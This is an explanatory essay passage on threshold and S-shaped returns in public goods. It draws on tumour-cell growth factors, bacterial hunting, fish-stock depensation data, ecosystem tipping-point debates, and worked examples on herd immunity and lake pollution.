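Some tumour cells produce a growth factor, IGF-II, that also helps neighbouring cells that don't produce it. Archetti and colleagues tested this in pancreatic cancer cells in 2015. According to *Senescence-Induced Chemoresistance in Triple Negative Breast Cancer and Evolution-Based Treatment Strategies*, the two cell types reached a stable mix, which shifted when the researchers changed the amount of growth factor. *Frequency-dependent returns* classifies the growth factor's benefits as S-shaped, as distinct from thresholds.

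*Neighborhood size-effects shape growing population dynamics in evolutionary public goods games* fitted a mathematical model to Archetti and colleagues' data. The model reproduced how the cells' growth depended on the mix, and confirmed that producing IGF-II brings less benefit when serum supplies plenty of nutrients. But nobody had measured how many cells share the growth factor that one cell releases, so the researchers had to try different numbers. Without that number, we can't tell from an S-shaped response to a molecule's concentration how much one more producer adds. One more producer could move the group across the steep part of the curve if it supplies a fifth of its neighbourhood's growth factor, but not if it supplies a thousandth.

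Biologists have reason to expect S-shaped responses to molecules because often several molecules must attach to a receptor or enzyme, and the first ones make it easier for others to attach. A low concentration then has little effect, while a moderate one can have a large effect. Khan (2024), in *The Limits of Our Explanation*, repeats this argument from Archetti and Scheuring and applies it to *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium that hunts other bacteria in swarms. The swarm's cells release enzymes that break open the prey, and any nearby cell can eat what spills out.

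Biologists usually describe this hunting as a linear public goods game, which makes it hard to explain why cells that release no enzymes do not take over. Khan suggests that the returns may instead be curved or have a threshold, so that the two types could coexist without punishing one another or favouring relatives. Hunting seems to require a dense group of cells, which is one reason to suspect a threshold. But single cells can sometimes kill prey, and each hunter may be reacting separately to chemicals that the prey release. In that case, dense swarms would not show that the cells are waiting for a quorum. Researchers have also not established how often cells free ride on these hunts in nature. The hunt is plausibly a step-level good, but nobody has shown that it is one.

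### Fish stocks

Fisheries are among the most common examples of natural thresholds. Kas and colleagues explain that catching another fish does more harm as a stock shrinks, until too few remain to reproduce. Fisheries scientists, by contrast, normally assume that as a stock starts to shrink, each adult faces less competition and produces more surviving young, which helps the stock recover. If the stock becomes very small, however, each adult may produce fewer young because the fish have trouble finding mates or are more exposed to predators. Biologists call this depensation, or an Allee effect.

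Barrett and Huynh (2025), in *Limit Reference Points and Equilibrium Stock Dynamics*, summarise the tests for it:

| What researchers compared | Stocks tested | Stocks with significant depensation |
|---|---|---|
| Adult stock and number of young | 128 | 3 |
| The same, with 15 more years of data | 113 | 4 |
| Stock size and growth before fishing | 109 | 8 |
| Adult stock and number of young in Atlantic herring, with a newer statistical method | 9 | 4 |

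The newer method also detected depensation in a cod stock off Newfoundland. Barrett and Huynh point out that a test can detect the effect only if the stock has been very small at some time, and that the early tests had little statistical power. Ray Hilborn and colleagues, who carried out the tests in the second and third rows, concluded in *The dynamics of fish populations at low abundance* that most of the evidence was against depensation but that they could not rule it out at very low stock sizes. We can therefore infer little about nearly exhausted stocks from the scarcity of positive results.

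Even where Barrett and Huynh accept that depensation exists, it is a bend in a curve rather than a step. They define the threshold as the stock size below which each adult starts to produce fewer young. For the five stocks, this was between 5% and 39% of the unfished stock, and estimates for the same stock varied with the equation they used. Still, the fishing rate that would eventually destroy a stock was often about half as high with depensation as without it.

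Overfishing can therefore be dangerous whether or not thresholds are common. *Too few fish too few offspring* (2024), from the Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences, describes an analysis of 81 stocks in the Northeast Atlantic. It found that if depensation exists and managers ignore it, they will be too optimistic, small stocks will take longer to recover, and some will be more likely to die out. The analysis calculated the effects depensation would have, not how many of the 81 stocks have it.

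Sudden changes in fish stocks are more common than detected depensation. *Detecting declines in fish stocks would help prevent the collapse of fisheries* (University of Montpellier, 2026) reports a study of 315 stocks worldwide between 1950 and 2020. More than a quarter had an abrupt change in productivity, the rate at which a stock would grow without fishing. Stocks that had suffered an abrupt decline were twice as likely to collapse, on average 12 years later.

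An earlier version of the study, *Ocean warming drives abrupt declines in fish productivity at global scale* by Pélissié, Devictor and colleagues, found that productivity fell abruptly in 42 stocks and rose abruptly in 39. Of the 42 that fell, 11 later collapsed, meaning that they dropped below a quarter of their average recorded size. Pélissié and colleagues counted a change as abrupt only if two separate methods agreed, and by that test 26% of stocks changed abruptly. Without that requirement, the share would have been 51%. Two earlier studies had put it at 39% and 46%.

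But a sudden change over time reflects a step in the production function only if productivity drops once the total catch passes a certain level. Pélissié and colleagues found that abrupt declines were more common where the sea had warmed most, and that fishing intensity alone did not explain them. A crew might therefore not have prevented such a decline by catching fewer fish. Crews' incentives depend on how productivity responds to their own catches, which this study did not measure.

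### Thresholds in ecosystems

Ecologists have debated natural thresholds more directly. Some ecosystems clearly have two states. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* lists shallow lakes that are clear and full of plants or murky with algae, reefs covered in coral or seaweed, and dry rangelands that are grassy or bare. *Disturbance theory for ecosystem ecologists* argues that threshold responses are common but hard to predict. Some ecosystems absorb heavy losses with a proportionally much smaller change in how they function, so a forest that loses half its trees to insects may lose much less than half its growth.

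These cases show that thresholds exist, but not how common they are. In 2020 a team of ecologists looked for thresholds in 36 existing meta-analyses, each pooling many experiments on the same question. Together these covered 4,601 measured effects of warming, fertiliser, land-use change, fishing and other pressures. If thresholds were common, responses should vary much more once the pressure passes the level at which some ecosystems change abruptly. They might also fall into two separate groups, one for ecosystems that had changed state and one for those that had not.

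| Result | Meta-analyses, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Response changed as the pressure increased | 23 |
| Spread of responses changed significantly | 8 |
| Spread changed in the way a threshold would predict | 3 |
| Responses fell into two or more separate groups | 0 |

The team concluded that ecosystems mostly respond gradually, with a lot of variation, and that managers should stop expecting to find thresholds. But the team's simulations weaken the evidence that thresholds are rare. The tests reliably found thresholds in clean artificial data but usually missed them when the data was moderately noisy.

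Critics replied in 2021 that thresholds can vary between lakes or forests, and that pooling many sites hides them. They also argued that a manager who knows a threshold may exist will be more cautious, even without knowing where it is. *Measuring components of ecological resilience in long-term ecological datasets* responds to the 2020 team with evidence from sediment layers, which record several times when a whole ecosystem reorganised in response to outside changes. Short experiments would miss such events.

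The team answered that researchers rarely publish a study just to report finding no threshold, so a long list of positive cases can't show what share of ecosystems has one. This is a strong objection to estimating prevalence from case studies, and it also applies to the lists of examples in the public goods literature, since authors choose examples that illustrate their point. *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science* traces much of the dispute to differences in what people study, such as a single reef or the whole planet, and in whether they look for statistical patterns or mechanisms.

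Abrupt losses can also occur without a tipping point. *Clustered warming tolerances and the nonlinear risks of biodiversity loss* (2025) explains that if many species in one place can tolerate nearly the same maximum temperature, a little extra warming can eliminate many of them at once. If their limits are spread out, the same total loss happens gradually, even though each species still has its own threshold. Losses without a tipping point should stop increasing once the warming stops, while a system past a tipping point may not recover even if the warming is reversed.

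### Why a threshold can look smooth to a contributor

Some well-known thresholds are not steps. Vaccination produces herd immunity once enough people are immune that each infected person passes the disease to fewer than one other on average. In the standard model of an epidemic, if each infected person would otherwise infect three others and the vaccine protects completely, the threshold is two thirds of the population. The table shows the risk to people who have not had the vaccine.

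| Share of people vaccinated | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 67% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unvaccinated person's chance of infection | 94% | 88% | 73% | 31% | 0% |

The risk falls faster as vaccination approaches the threshold, where it reaches zero and stays there, but it never jumps. In a town of 10,000, one more vaccination reduces each unvaccinated person's risk by at most about 0.06 percentage points. The returns are non-linear and fairly steep, but no individual can provide herd immunity by being the last to get vaccinated.

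A physical step can look just as smooth if each contribution is tiny and nobody knows exactly where the step is. Suppose 100,000 households around a lake each release 10 kg of pollution a year, or 1,000 tonnes in total. Above some critical level the lake turns murky, which costs each household $500. Scientists know only that this level is equally likely to be anywhere between 900 and 1,100 tonnes. A household can stop polluting for $20.

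A household that stops polluting cuts the chance of a murky lake by one in 20,000, which is worth 2.5 cents to that household and $2,500 to all the households together. Each household that stops has the same effect, so returns within the range are linear, and a self-interested household keeps polluting. It would gain by stopping only if scientists narrowed the range to less than 250 kg, or 0.025% of the total. The households therefore face the gradual problem that Abele and Stasser described, even though the lake has the sharp threshold that Taylor and Ward described.

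The same lake has a step for larger contributors. Suppose the households live in five towns of equal size, and each town can cut its pollution by 100 tonnes at the same cost per kilogram, for a total of $200,000. One such cut brings the total pollution down to 900 tonnes and removes the 50% chance that the lake turns murky. That is worth $5 million to the town making the cut, so each town would act if it expected the others not to. A second cut would add no benefit. The five towns therefore face a volunteer's dilemma, while their residents, deciding separately, face a linear public goods game.
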